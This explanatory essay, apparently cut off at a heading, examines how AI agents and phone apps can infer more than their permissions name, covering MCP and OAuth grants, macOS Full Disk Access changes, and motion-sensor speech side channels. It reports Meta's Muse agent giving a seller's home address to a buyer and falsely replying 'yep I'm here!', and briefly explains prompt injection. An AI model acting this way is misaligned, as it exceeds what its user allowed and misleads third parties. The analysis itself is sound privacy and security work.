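# What AI agents can infer from the access they are granted, and why permission systems miss it

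## What a permission grants and what can be inferred from it

A permission is a rule that lets a program use a particular data source, device or action, such as the calendar, the camera or sending text messages. Phone owners have answered permission prompts for more than a decade, and people now grant similar permissions to AI agents, the language models that search, book and write on their behalf. A permission can seem to give a program a fixed amount of information. For example, someone who lets a program read their calendar expects it to learn only what is in the calendar.

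Research on phone sensors since the 2010s, and on language models in 2025 and 2026, has shown that a reader can often learn far more from a source than its name suggests. For example, motion sensors pick up traces of speech, and calendar entries can point to a person's health. A reader that combines several sources learns even more, and agents do this routinely. An agent may go through a calendar, an inbox and a map to arrange one dinner. Permission systems, however, mostly deal with one source at a time.

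### Agents, tools and sandboxes

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, reading their results and choosing the next step. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gives a wider definition that includes any system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an agent works. The agent receives instructions, fetches further material from other resources based on them, processes it, possibly takes action, and returns a response. It may repeat the fetching step many times, giving the model more information each time.

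Each request an agent makes to an outside program or service is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name, a set of arguments and the result. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools that other parties run. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to an announcement by the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A sample call in the announcement uses the tool "search" with the argument "otters". The project's first example of how MCP can be used is an agent that reads a Google Calendar. In that kind of call, the argument would be a range of dates and the result would be the calendar entries for those dates.

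A sandbox is a confined environment that limits which files, devices, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* explains that every iPhone app from an outside developer has its own home directory, cannot read other apps' files, and can reach anything else only through services the operating system provides. Android apps run in a similar sandbox. A permission allows an app to reach something outside its sandbox.

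The usual rule in computer security is the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its task needs. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, part of Google's documentation for programmers, calls much the same idea data minimization. The principle is easiest to follow when a developer can list the needs in advance, as with a torch app, which needs the light. An agent told to "sort out my trip" might need nearly anything. Booth and colleagues ask industry, as an open question, how anyone can establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project.

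### How phones gate data

Phones have the most familiar permission system, and most of the research on inference has focused on it. Android sorts permissions by risk. It grants "normal" permissions automatically when the user installs an app, because Google judges that they present very little risk to privacy. Apps have to ask the user for "runtime" permissions, which Google also calls dangerous and which cover things like location and contacts. According to Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*, the prompt shows what permission the app wants but not why. It refers to a group of related permissions rather than the exact one the developer requested. The user can refuse, allow the access once, or allow it from then on.

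iOS works along similar lines, with one visible difference. Apple's *Protected resources* requires the developer to supply a sentence explaining why the app needs the resource, and the prompt displays it. Apple also splits some resources more finely. An app can ask to add events to a calendar without reading it, to add pictures to the photo library without seeing the rest, or to know the phone's location only while the app is in the foreground. These options are worth having, since they cut down the raw data that reaches the app. They place no limit on what the app's developer may work out from the data that does reach it.

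The phone also does not track data once an app has it. Instead, according to *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), Google and Apple require developers to declare what data an app collects and whether it shares that data with third parties. Both companies check the declaration when they review the app and display it in the app store. But the analysis happens on the developer's own servers, where neither company can look, and Google tells developers that it cannot determine on their behalf how they handle user data. Users can later revoke further access through the settings described in Apple's *Protecting app access to user data*, but by then an app may have copied years of photos to a server.

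Location is a partial exception. Android's *9.1. Permissions*, which sets rules for device makers, requires the user's consent before an app receives the phone's coordinates or data from which it could estimate them, such as the name of the Wi-Fi network or the identifier of the nearest phone mast. Google has made the permission cover a known inference. This method works for inferences that somebody has already noticed and listed.

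### Access and inference

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a founding paper of the field, defines *access* in its glossary as the ability to make use of information stored in a computer system, and to authorize as to grant that ability. Access control decides, request by request, whether a program may read a source. Inference is what a reader concludes from the source after reading it, and it can include facts the source doesn't state. In an example that Radway and colleagues use, a shop's records list purchases and don't mention pregnancy, but a customer who often buys prenatal vitamins and maternity clothing may well be pregnant. They argue that a user who lets a phone app see a photo likewise gives it both the bytes of the photo and whatever inferences the photo makes possible.

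The *nominal scope* of a permission is the information it appears to grant, judging by its name and prompt. For a calendar permission, that is a list of events with their times and places. *Inferential reach* is what a given reader could conclude from the access, and how accurately, including by combining it with other data the reader has. Because reach depends on the reader as well as the permission, it can grow while the permission stays the same. Radway and colleagues point out that the advertising industry long worked from highly structured text, such as purchase histories and coordinates, whereas recent models can also interpret photos, videos and inboxes. A photo permission granted in 2015 still covers the same old files, but a reader today can infer much more from them.

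Reach can exceed scope in several ways. One is a *side channel*, a measurable by-product of a system's normal operation that reveals something it was not meant to convey. In 1943 an engineer at Bell Telephone noticed that an encrypting teletype produced spikes on an oscilloscope that revealed the decrypted text. The timing, power use and sound of computations have since been used to reveal information too. On phones the by-product often comes from a *zero-permission sensor*, which an app can read without asking the user. On many phones the accelerometer, which measures movement, is one of these. The user sees no prompt, so the nominal scope is close to nothing, however great the reach.

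The other route is *aggregation inference*, which means reaching a sensitive conclusion from several accesses that were each allowable on their own. Designers of statistical databases ran into this problem decades ago, when they found that people could piece together a protected fact from answers that looked harmless individually. Access control is badly placed to catch it because no one makes a forbidden request. Access control is still useful, since a reader that never receives the photos cannot infer anything from them. But to limit aggregation, the control has to act on something besides the single request, for instance through labels that travel with data or a cap on total disclosure of the kind that differential privacy provides.

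### A worked example

How much difference does aggregation make? A small calculation gives a feel for it. The numbers are fictitious.

In a hypothetical town of 8,000 people, 5% have a private medical condition. One signal of the condition appears in calendars and another in photo libraries. Half of the people with the condition show each signal, compared with 5% of everyone else, so each signal is ten times as common among people with the condition. The signals are also *conditionally independent*, meaning that within each group, people who show one signal are no more or less likely than the rest to show the other.

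Bayes' rule gives the reader's new estimate. In its simplest form it works on odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × (how common the signal is with the trait ÷ how common it is without)

The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. One signal multiplies them by ten, which makes 10 to 19, a probability of 10/29 or about 34%. The second signal multiplies them by ten again. That makes 100 to 19, a probability of 100/119 or about 84%. Counting heads gives the same result:

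| What the reader has seen | People with the trait | People without it | Probability of the trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 400 | 7,600 | 5% |
| The calendar signal | 200 | 380 | about 34% |
| The photo signal | 200 | 380 | about 34% |
| Both signals | 100 | 19 | about 84% |

Suppose a reviewer counts a permission as safe if it leaves the probability of the condition below 50%. The calendar and the photos each pass at 34%. For a program that holds both permissions, the probability rises to 84%, but nobody has reviewed the combination. Adding the separate effects would underestimate this probability. Each signal alone adds about 29 percentage points, which suggests a total of about 64%, but the real figure is higher because the signals multiply the odds.

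Weak signals behave the same way, which I think is the more uncomfortable result for a system that waves through "low-risk" sources.

A signal that is only twice as common among people with the condition as among people without it raises the estimate from 5% to just under 10%. Five such signals, if independent in the same sense, raise it to about 63%.

These figures depend heavily on the sources being independent. If the calendar entry and the photo both come from the same hospital visit, the second adds little to the first, and if one is a copy of the other, the estimate stays at 34%. Real sources overlap to some degree, so researchers have to measure the gain from combining them.

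An accuracy figure means little by itself. In the same town, a program that answers "no" for every resident is right 95% of the time without using any data about them. That 95% is the *baseline guess*, or how often a guesser gets the attribute right without the data in question. Baselines vary widely, so 50% accuracy would be a large gain when guessing one digit out of ten, where the baseline is 10%, but no gain on a yes-or-no question with an even split.

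Overall accuracy can also hide a gain. A reader with only the calendar signal should still answer "no" for everybody, because even the people who show the signal probably lack the condition. Its accuracy stays at 95%, so a test of the calendar permission alone would show no improvement over the baseline. With both signals, the reader does best by answering "yes" for the 119 people who show both. Its accuracy rises only to 96%, but it correctly identifies 100 people with the condition and wrongly flags only 19. Among those 119 people, 84% have the condition, compared with 5% of everyone.

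### Who does the inferring

Reach depends on the reader, and an agent involves at least three possible readers: the agent itself, a service it calls, and a person or program that receives its output.

The agent usually sees the most. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which the application that the person uses is the host. The host opens a separate connection to each outside service, or server, and keeps the material from all of them in one place, along with the full conversation history. In the fictitious town, the host is the reader at 84%. If the model runs on a company's machines, that company may be in the same position. MCP does little to restrain a reader at this point, because it covers the exchange of context and lets each application decide how to manage the context it receives.

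A service should see far less. One of MCP's design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers, and the host has to enforce this. A calendar service and a photo service that don't share data with each other would each stay at 34%. However, the agent writes the arguments of each call after reading everything else. If it asks a restaurant service for a quiet table near a cancer clinic, on a Thursday after four, the service receives information from a calendar it has no permission to read. The service can also keep the requests it receives and compare them with its own records.

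The person who receives an agent's output may have no permission to see the data behind it. An office assistant might draw on a personnel database and a manager's calendar to tell a colleague why a meeting moved. The assistant was permitted to read both sources, but the colleague had no right to see either. Booth and colleagues raise this case in their questions to industry. They ask how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of the data an agent combines when it gains new tools, and how the organisation should decide whether the person asking may see the combined answer.

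## How people grant AI agents access today

An AI agent usually gets its access in one of four ways: through a sign-in to an online account, a list of tools, an operating system setting, or a connection that the maker of a consumer agent has built in. These differ in what they grant, how long the grant lasts and how much the person sees. None has a standard way to specify what the agent may conclude from the data, including what it may conclude by combining data.

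### Online accounts and tool lists

Most online services let outside programs in through OAuth, a standard that lets people grant access without handing over their passwords. The agent sends the person to the service's sign-in page, where a consent screen lists the access the agent is requesting. If the person agrees, the service issues the agent a token, a string of characters that the agent attaches to each request. The token carries one or more *scopes*, each of which names a kind of data and what the agent may do with it, such as reading files or sending email. Google Drive, for instance, has a scope for viewing and downloading every file in the account, and a narrower one for only the files that the person uses with the app requesting access.

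An access token typically expires after about an hour, but the service often issues a second one that lets the agent renew the first without asking the person again. The grant can therefore last until the person finds the setting to revoke it. The scope also stays the same whether the agent opens one invoice or reads ten years of letters. How much the agent reads strongly affects what it can infer, since it can learn of a trip from one hotel bill but may be able to detect an affair from a hundred.

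An agent that uses MCP receives a list of tools from each server it connects to. Each entry gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it accepts. The server can add hints, for example that a tool only reads data, but the agent cannot reliably check them. Applications differ in what they show the person. Many display the tool's name and arguments before a call and offer to allow it once or always. Permission granted with "always" lasts until the person changes it. A server can also revise its list during a connection, so the tools available later may differ from the ones the person reviewed.

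For tools, the unit of access is a function. A tool called "search mail" can return one message or thousands. Its description covers what the tool does, and its developer could hardly know what the results would reveal when combined with those of someone else's tool. The number of tools makes reviewing them even harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions. It also cites research showing that MCP servers often run with broad access to the machine they are on. A person who approves a calendar tool may therefore be starting a program that can read much more than a calendar.

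### Full Disk Access on the Mac

A Mac has prompts much like a phone's, but it also has a permission, Full Disk Access, that bypasses most of them. This permission exists so that backup programs can copy everything, and it has no end date. According to Apple's description, reproduced in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS* (Heer, 2026), an app with Full Disk Access can read, change, delete and export all the files on the Mac without asking. These include messages, emails, photos and the data of the Mac's other users.

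Moren (2026), in *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*, compares giving an agent Full Disk Access to giving it power of attorney. On a phone, an agent gets only what the phone's owner chooses to share, and some limits stay in place whatever the owner permits. Moren also sees why agent makers would want access to the whole disk, since asking once is far easier than listing every store of data the agent might need.

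In early October 2026 Apple announced that it would restrict the permission, citing AI agents as one reason. In the announcement, reprinted in Heer's *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (2026), Apple accused some developers of exposing users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding. It warned that the risks "will grow substantially" as agents become more capable and autonomous. As Pogorelec notes in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026), a messaging app with this access can also compromise the privacy of the people its user writes to, and those people never see a prompt.

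Apple's reasoning is close to the idea of inferential reach. Although the permission covers the same files as before, Apple considers it more dangerous because the program holding it has changed. But Apple wrote about exposure and autonomy, not about what an agent could infer.

A dispute over Muse, an agent that Meta released in September, had broken out shortly before the announcement, and several commentators linked the two. The journalist Jason Aten wrote in *Inc.* that Muse had read and uploaded private messages from his Mac without permission. Heer explains that Muse would have needed two grants to do this: Full Disk Access from macOS and a "Messages Connector" inside Muse. Aten says he declined the connector and later found it switched on. The developer Jeff Johnson says Aten had granted Full Disk Access himself. Tsai (2026), who quotes Johnson in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw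 Tightening*, complains that macOS gives users no way to see what an app did with its access. With such a record, Aten could have settled at least part of the question in a few minutes.

Apple published the details on 16 November, with a test version of macOS 27.3. According to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), when a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default is now to choose particular folders. To grant access to the whole disk, the user has to select "Bypass System Protections", click a separate red button for each type of data and enter a password.

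Apple divided a second broad permission. Previously, a single switch let an app send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app. Users can now give an automation tool access to Mail but not Messages, for example (Hackett, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, 2026). *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that users can also make an app ask for permission each time, and that an indicator appears when one app controls another.

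At first, an app could not tell the system which folders it needed, so its developer had to explain to users which ones to pick. Apple's later test version lets apps request specific "Private Folders", according to *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026).

Much stays the same. Existing grants remain valid, so an agent that already had access to the whole disk keeps it. Makers of backup and assistive software can apply to keep the old procedure for new users. Tsai would have liked a read-only option, both as a user and as a developer, but the November version had none. There is good reason not to go much further, because a strict rule aimed at agents could break many other programs that use the permission. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, rejects the idea that the permission is mainly for backups and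 has granted it to launchers, a newsreader and an American football game.

One of the new warnings is that an app with access to the whole disk may be able to "browse as you", including on bank and medical accounts. This is useful because few people would guess it from the word "disk", but it still describes further access rather than what the app could infer.

The folder option limits inference more than the warning does. An agent that can read only a folder of invoices can't combine them with anything else on the disk. But if the user picks a second folder, macOS treats that as a separate choice, just as the reviewer in the fictitious town passes the calendar and the photos separately, at 34% each.

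A user can also give an agent access without adding it to the list of permitted apps. On a Mac, a command-line program, which has no windows of its own, gets its file access through the app that started it, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) explains. Many people give Full Disk Access to Terminal, the app for typing commands, for this reason. An agent started from Terminal would then have access to the whole disk, but the settings page would list only Terminal.

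### A home address in a chat reply

A second dispute centred on Muse's connection to Facebook Marketplace. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, wanted to sell a keyboard there and tried Muse on the listing as an experiment. The Associated Press' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) opens with his case.

*Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the Guardian's reporting, which is the fullest account. Muse wrote all the messages sent on behalf of the seller, Robb. When a buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available, Muse immediately said yes, agreed a price with him and gave him an address in Toronto. A few hours later, Usman went there with his family and messaged to say he had arrived. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", but no one met them, and he gave up after 20 minutes. Robb was not at home and knew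 nothing about the exchange.

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but says he never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he attributes what happened to a standing setting for Marketplace messages and had expected to be asked for approval again before anyone visited. In late September Meta was still investigating. Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted within them.

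Robb typed in the address and Muse passed it on, so this was a disclosure, not an inference. The problem was when Muse shared the address and with whom, not simply that it had too much access, since an agent can hardly arrange a pickup without knowing where the item is.

A standing permission to answer messages does not specify which facts the agent may include in its answers, and this would apply to inferred facts too. If Muse had worked out from a calendar that Robb was away until Sunday, a setting like this would not have distinguished that conclusion from "still available".

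### Predicting what a person would allow

Asking about every item would have protected Robb, but it would also make an agent much less useful. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither of the usual kinds of permission suits agents. Permissions that users grant at installation work only if someone knows in advance what the program will need. Prompts at the moment of use work when an app needs one or two things, but an agent may need many for a single errand. The paper proposes software that predicts how the user would answer.

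To see how people decide, the researchers recruited 205 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. The participants used a website to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding what data it could share in short scenarios about topics such as health and fitness, finance, and entertainment. The researchers told them that outside tools might be malicious or collect more data than needed.

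Even so, participants commonly allowed more than a task required (over-permissioning) or withheld something it did require (under-permissioning). Their decisions varied with the context, the type of data and how much they cared about privacy. Within a context, though, they were fairly consistent and often agreed with one another.

The predictor uses both regularities. It gives a language model some of the person's earlier decisions as examples. It also draws on the decisions of people with similar preferences through *collaborative filtering*, a method online shops use to recommend products. The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When it answered only if it was confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left some requests undecided. With no record of the person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, and a record from one to four queries improved that by 10.8%.

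These figures need a baseline guess, and two others in the paper make it possible to estimate one. The system's precision was 92.8% and its recall was 85.2%. If both refer to approvals, precision is the share of predicted approvals that the person really gave, and recall is the share of real approvals that the system predicted. Only one mix of answers fits these two figures and an accuracy of 85.1%. For every 1,000 decisions, it works out roughly as follows:

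| | System allows | System refuses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person would allow | 593 | 103 | 696 |
| Person would refuse | 46 | 258 | 304 |

A program that allowed everything would therefore be right about 70% of the time, and the version with no history would do no better on a similar mix of decisions. The full system beats that 70% by about 15 percentage points, and most of its mistakes are overly cautious. But it would still share data in about 15% of the cases where the person would have refused (46 of 304), which may be tolerable for a favourite film but much less so for a diagnosis.

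The system predicts consent to sharing types of data. Participants decide whether a tool may have, say, their date of birth, and the system learns to make similar decisions about other items. Wu and colleagues mention a case in which a person objects to the inference but not to sharing the data. Someone booking a flight may prefer to type in the departure city rather than have the agent infer it from the phone's GPS, even though the travel tool gets the same city either way.

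A person's past decisions, such as a yes to "city" and a no to "GPS location", can roughly capture limits on what an agent may infer when one data type leads to one conclusion. They don't cover a conclusion drawn from five data types that the person allowed on five different days. A system could ask about that conclusion as if it were another data type, but it would first have to detect that the agent had drawn it.

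### Deciding at each tool call

Surapani and colleagues focus on when and where to check consent, rather than on predicting it. In a review of 89 sources from 2023 to 2026, they argue that a system should authorise each tool call as it happens, rather than trust an agent permanently at sign-in. For each call, the system would check the operation, its target and its arguments. It would also check the chain of people and programs that delegated the task, what they delegated, the current session, and where the content behind the request came from.

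That last item matters because an agent can act on text from a stranger. An email may contain instructions that the agent follows with its owner's authority. This attack is called *prompt injection*, and the review treats it as a form of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a go-between uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The office assistant that draws on a personnel database to answer a colleague does much the same, even if nobody intends harm.

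The review sets out seven requirements for agent authorisation, adapted from long-established principles such as least privilege and checking every access. All are meant to let a person delegate a limited task, see what the agent did with its authority, intervene while it is working and contest the result afterwards. The fourth requirement is a limit on aggregation. Surapani and colleagues find that existing mechanisms do not meet it, and they name it and enforcement while the agent is running as the two main gaps.

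Their model helps explain why this requirement is so hard to meet. It has two maps of an agent's work, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where information came from and can go. In a well-designed system, authority cannot grow as it passes down the chain. If a person lets an agent read one calendar, the agent cannot let a helper program read two.

Information can also build up as helpers report back to the agent that sent them. Suppose an agent sends out three helpers, each allowed to read one source, and all three report back. Every transfer of authority is correct and every call passes its check, yet the agent ends up with the contents of all three sources. To limit this, a system would need a running record of what the agent has received and some assessment of what that information reveals when combined. An OAuth token contains neither. Experiments on combining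 tools measure how much an agent can piece together in this way, and labels that follow data from one call to the next could supply part of that record.

### The case for permissions that name sources

The main strength of permissions tied to sources is that they can be enforced. An operating system can block access to a folder because the system handles every request to open a file. It can't block a conclusion the same way, because the conclusion forms inside a model, often on another company's server. Refusing access to a source also prevents inferences from it that nobody has discovered yet. A rule against inferring pregnancy, by contrast, would have to anticipate every kind of data that might reveal it, including shopping lists, calendars and photos.

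Source permissions are also easier to audit. A company can list what each app on its computers may reach, and an investigator can compare that list with a log of file reads. Apple could add the record that Tsai complains is missing from macOS, and doing so wouldn't change what a permission is. But nobody can keep a comparable log of the conclusions an app's developer has drawn.

Apple's list of permissions that organisations can preset on managed devices includes Bluetooth, the camera, the microphone and location, and most people have some idea what these are. A prompt that read "this app will be able to tell, with 84% confidence, whether you have a certain illness" would be more informative, but someone would have to calculate the figure for each user and each combination of apps, and recalculate it whenever a better model came out.

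However, a familiar name doesn't always make it clear why an app wants access. Moren, who covers Apple for a living, describes turning down requests for Bluetooth or the local network for this reason. In its security guide, Apple promises users "full transparency, consent and control over what apps are doing with their data", but its permissions mostly control which data the apps get.

Source permissions could take some account of how sources combine without trying to regulate the conclusions an agent draws. On devices that organisations manage, Apple now offers a single prompt that covers several permissions and gives the organisation's reason for wanting them. If the user taps "Allow", no further prompts appear. The prompt is meant for convenience, but anyone who answers it is deciding about a set of sources, so a warning about what the set could reveal would fit there better than in any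 of the separate prompts.

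## Recovering speech from phone motion sensors

An app needs permission to record speech through a phone's microphone, but speech also reaches the motion sensors, which Android apps can read without asking the user. Since 2014, researchers have recovered some speech from these sensors. Their experiments involved ordinary apps, but an AI agent on a phone works under the same permissions.

Phones have two main motion sensors, the accelerometer and the gyroscope, which measures rotation. Apps use them to count steps, turn the screen and steer games. Other researchers have used the same sensors to infer what people type and where they are.

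Sound is vibration, so a loudspeaker shakes whatever it touches, and a sensitive motion sensor nearby picks up some of the shaking. How much speech can be recovered depends heavily on the *sampling rate*, the number of readings the sensor delivers each second. A sensor needs at least two readings per vibration to capture it properly, so 200 readings a second are enough for only the lowest part of a human voice. Higher sounds still leave traces, but these overlap with the lower ones and are hard to separate.

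### Spoken digits and a gyroscope

Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly were the first to report, in *Gyrophone* (2014), that a phone's gyroscope could pick up speech. They used loudspeakers with a subwoofer to play recordings of ten people reading digits, at about the volume of a loud conversation, while a phone on the same desk recorded its gyroscope readings. The vocabulary had eleven words, because the speakers said both "zero" and "oh", so a random guess would be right about 9% of the time.

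The software recognised 65% of the words spoken by a single speaker whose voice it had trained on, but only 17% for a mixed-sex group of ten speakers and at best 26% for a single-sex group. It also picked the right speaker out of ten 50% of the time (10% by chance) and the right gender 84% of the time (50% by chance).

These are the best results from three recognition methods on one phone, Google's Nexus 4. The other two methods scored 15% and 5% on the single speaker's words. On a Samsung Galaxy S III, no method got more than 12% of the mixed group's digits right, which is close to guessing. The single-speaker test used only 44 recordings, so 65% is about 29 words. Combining readings from two phones raised the score to 77%, or about five more words.

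Michalevsky and colleagues chose digits because people read out card numbers over the phone. At 65% accuracy per digit, software would get all 16 digits of a card number right about once in a thousand attempts, if its errors were independent. That is far better than guessing, but far worse than what a working microphone would allow. The researchers said they wanted to indicate a risk and had not tried to build the best possible speech recogniser.

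At the time, neither Android nor iOS required permission to read the gyroscope. Web pages could read it too, so an attacker might not have needed an app. Firefox on Android gave a page the same 200 readings a second that an app could get, while Chrome allowed 25. Operating systems limited the sampling rate mainly to save power. Michalevsky and colleagues suggested limiting it for privacy as well, with a low rate for everyone and a permission for any app that needed more. Google adopted something close to this seven years later.

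### Live voices

Press coverage of this research gave the impression that a phone's motion sensors could overhear the people around it. Anand and Saxena (2018), in *Speechless*, pointed out that nobody had tested this. In the earlier experiments all the speech had come from loudspeakers. They compared the sensor readings of a Nexus 5 in silence with its readings in six situations:

| Source of the speech | Effect on accelerometer | Effect on gyroscope |
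| --- | --- | --- |
| Loudspeaker with subwoofer, on the same table as the phone | Yes | Possibly |
| The same loudspeaker, on a separate surface | None seen | None seen |
| Laptop speakers, on the same table | Possibly | None seen |
| Another phone's loudspeaker, on a separate surface | None seen | None seen |
| A person speaking normally, 10 cm away | None seen | None seen |
| A person shouting as loudly as possible | None seen | None seen |

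The first two rows contain the main evidence. With the loudspeaker on the phone's table, the accelerometer's vertical readings swung by up to 7 metres per second squared, compared with about 0.1 in silence. The effect disappeared when the researchers played the loudspeaker at the same volume on a separate surface, so the vibrations had travelled through the table, not the air. Anand and Saxena think the same was probably true of the 2014 experiment, in which case it revealed little about conversations between people in a room.

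In the tests with live voices, ten volunteers read digits aloud while sitting without touching the table. Even their shouting had no visible effect on the motion sensor readings.

A result of "none seen" does not rule out an effect, however, because Anand and Saxena looked for changes in the readings and did not try to recognise words. They also saw no effect of speech on the gyroscope when the loudspeaker was on the same table as the phone, although Michalevsky and colleagues had recognised digits from a gyroscope in much the same arrangement. Trained software can evidently find patterns that this kind of comparison misses, and the "possibly" entries in the table allow for that. Later researchers have largely accepted the finding about live voices and have looked for sources of sound closer to the sensor.

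### The phone's own speakers

The sound source closest to a phone's motion sensors is the phone's own loudspeaker. In *Motion Sensor-based Privacy Attack on Smartphones*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this source with a system they named Spearphone. In one comparison, the accelerometer responded about four times as strongly to its own phone's loudspeaker as to another phone playing at the same volume and distance on a shared table.

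On a speakerphone call, the speech at risk is that of the person at the other end, whose voice comes out of the loudspeaker. That person has no say in which apps are on the phone and never sees a permission prompt, much like people whose messages can be read by an app with Full Disk Access on someone else's Mac. The loudspeaker also plays videos and voice assistants' replies, which can reveal the phone owner's interests.

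Anand and colleagues tested three phones on a table, using recordings of ten people saying digits. They measured accuracy with the F-measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Scores for identifying the speaker's gender ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Scores for identifying which of the ten people was speaking ranged from 0.69 to 0.94, compared with 0.10 for guessing. According to a later summary in *EarSpy* (Mahdad, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), Spearphone could also recognise about 80% of digits, compared with roughly 10% for guessing.

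The system needed training recordings from each model of phone, which makes the attack harder to carry out against strangers. It also could not recover a caller's voice from the earpiece, the small speaker held to the ear. On the phone tested, an LG G3, the earpiece had no detectable effect on the accelerometer readings, even at full volume.

Mahdad and colleagues re-examined the earpiece because some manufacturers had replaced it with a larger speaker that provides stereo sound and also handles calls. Speech from the earpiece barely showed up in the accelerometer readings on an older phone, the OnePlus 3T, but it did show up on the newer OnePlus 7T. The new speaker had increased what an app could infer from the accelerometer, even though the sensor's permission had not changed.

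The best results all came from the OnePlus 7T:

| Task | Accuracy | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender of the speaker | 98.7% | 50% |
| Which of three speakers | 91.2% | 33% |
| Which of four speakers, from a different set of recordings | 64.6% | 25% |
| Which of ten digits | 56.4% | 10% |

The digit score is inflated because it covers only the spoken digits that the software located in the readings. It found 788 of the 1,500 digits played. If it recognised 56.4% of those, it got about 445 right, or 30% of the total. The researchers also left out three of the six speakers in the dataset because their recordings were noisy or uneven in volume. On the second phone, a OnePlus 9, the best digit score was about 42%.

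The researchers played the recordings one category at a time and recorded each set in a single session. If the hand's grip or the sensor changed slowly during the session, the software could have used that change, instead of the speech, to tell the categories apart. They repeated the gender test with the phone in a clamp and got 97.3%, so hand movement probably doesn't explain that result, but the clamp would not rule out sensor drift.

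### Android's cap on motion sensors

Before these earpiece results came out, Google had already capped the accelerometer and gyroscope at 200 readings a second by default in Android 12, released in 2021. In a copy of the Android source code kept by the e Foundation, which develops its own version of the system, the cap appears as a minimum gap of 5,000 microseconds between readings.

An app can still read the motion sensors up to 200 times a second without any permission. To get a higher rate, typically 400 to 500 readings a second, it has to declare a special permission. The developer lists this permission in the app's files, where Google can question it when reviewing the app for its store, but the user sees no prompt.

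Android 12 also introduced two switches that turn off the microphone and the camera for every app. When a user turns off the microphone this way, Android limits the motion sensors to 200 readings a second, even for apps that have declared the special permission. Like the location permission, which also covers the names of Wi-Fi networks, this rule restricts a second source of the same information.

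Most apps seem to manage without the higher rate. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (Ji, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites a study of apps that had used the fastest available rate on Android 10. Fewer than 4% of them declared the new permission on Android 12.

The cap could not have stopped everything, since Michalevsky and colleagues got their results at 200 readings a second. When Mahdad and colleagues repeated their gender test at that rate, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The LG G3 in the Spearphone experiments delivered 120 readings a second, yet the system scored 0.91 at identifying which of ten people was speaking. An app that stays within the cap may still learn something about who is speaking.

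Unrestricted speech is harder to recover than spoken digits, because the software has to choose from thousands of words and guessing almost never works. *I Spy You* (Zhang, Liu and Gowda, 2023) reported word accuracy of 53.3% to 59.9% with vocabularies of 2,000 to 10,000 words, using 500 sensor readings a second, well above Android's default limit. If that limit keeps software from following whole sentences, it gives useful protection even though it leaves the speaker's gender and identity exposed.

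### A second route through the camera

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues reported a way around Android's cap. Phone cameras use the gyroscope to correct for shaky hands. On many Android phones, the camera system passes the gyroscope readings to the app along with technical data about each picture, and the app needs only the camera permission to receive them. The cap does not cover readings delivered this way, although they come from the same gyroscope.

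The researchers tested 50 phones released by ten manufacturers between 2020 and 2026. Of these, 37 exposed gyroscope data through the camera, and 26 did so at rates above the cap. Twenty of the 26 delivered 400 to 500 readings a second. The other six, all released in 2025 or 2026, delivered 800 to 1,000, about twice what an app with the special permission normally gets.

These proportions don't measure how many phones in use have the problem. All 26 came from four groups of Chinese brands, and vivo and its sister brand iQOO accounted for 14 of them. Neither of the two Google phones exposed any usable gyroscope data this way, and the four Samsung phones exposed either none or about 30 readings a second. Phones with processors from the same family also differed widely, so the rate seems to depend on how the manufacturer sets up each model.

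Four of the six fastest phones had privacy switches for the camera and microphone, but the switches did not stop the data. When the researchers turned the camera off, an app with an open camera session received blank pictures but still got gyroscope readings at the full rate. Turning the microphone off slowed the ordinary sensor readings to about 200 a second, as Google intended, but did not affect the readings that came through the camera. Someone who had turned both off would reasonably think that the app could neither see nor hear.

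On five of the six phones, when one app opened the camera, a second app began receiving ordinary gyroscope readings at 400 to 500 a second instead of 200. The second app had neither the camera permission nor the special permission for fast readings. The cap therefore failed while the camera was running, even for the ordinary readings it was supposed to limit.

### How much speech the camera data reveals

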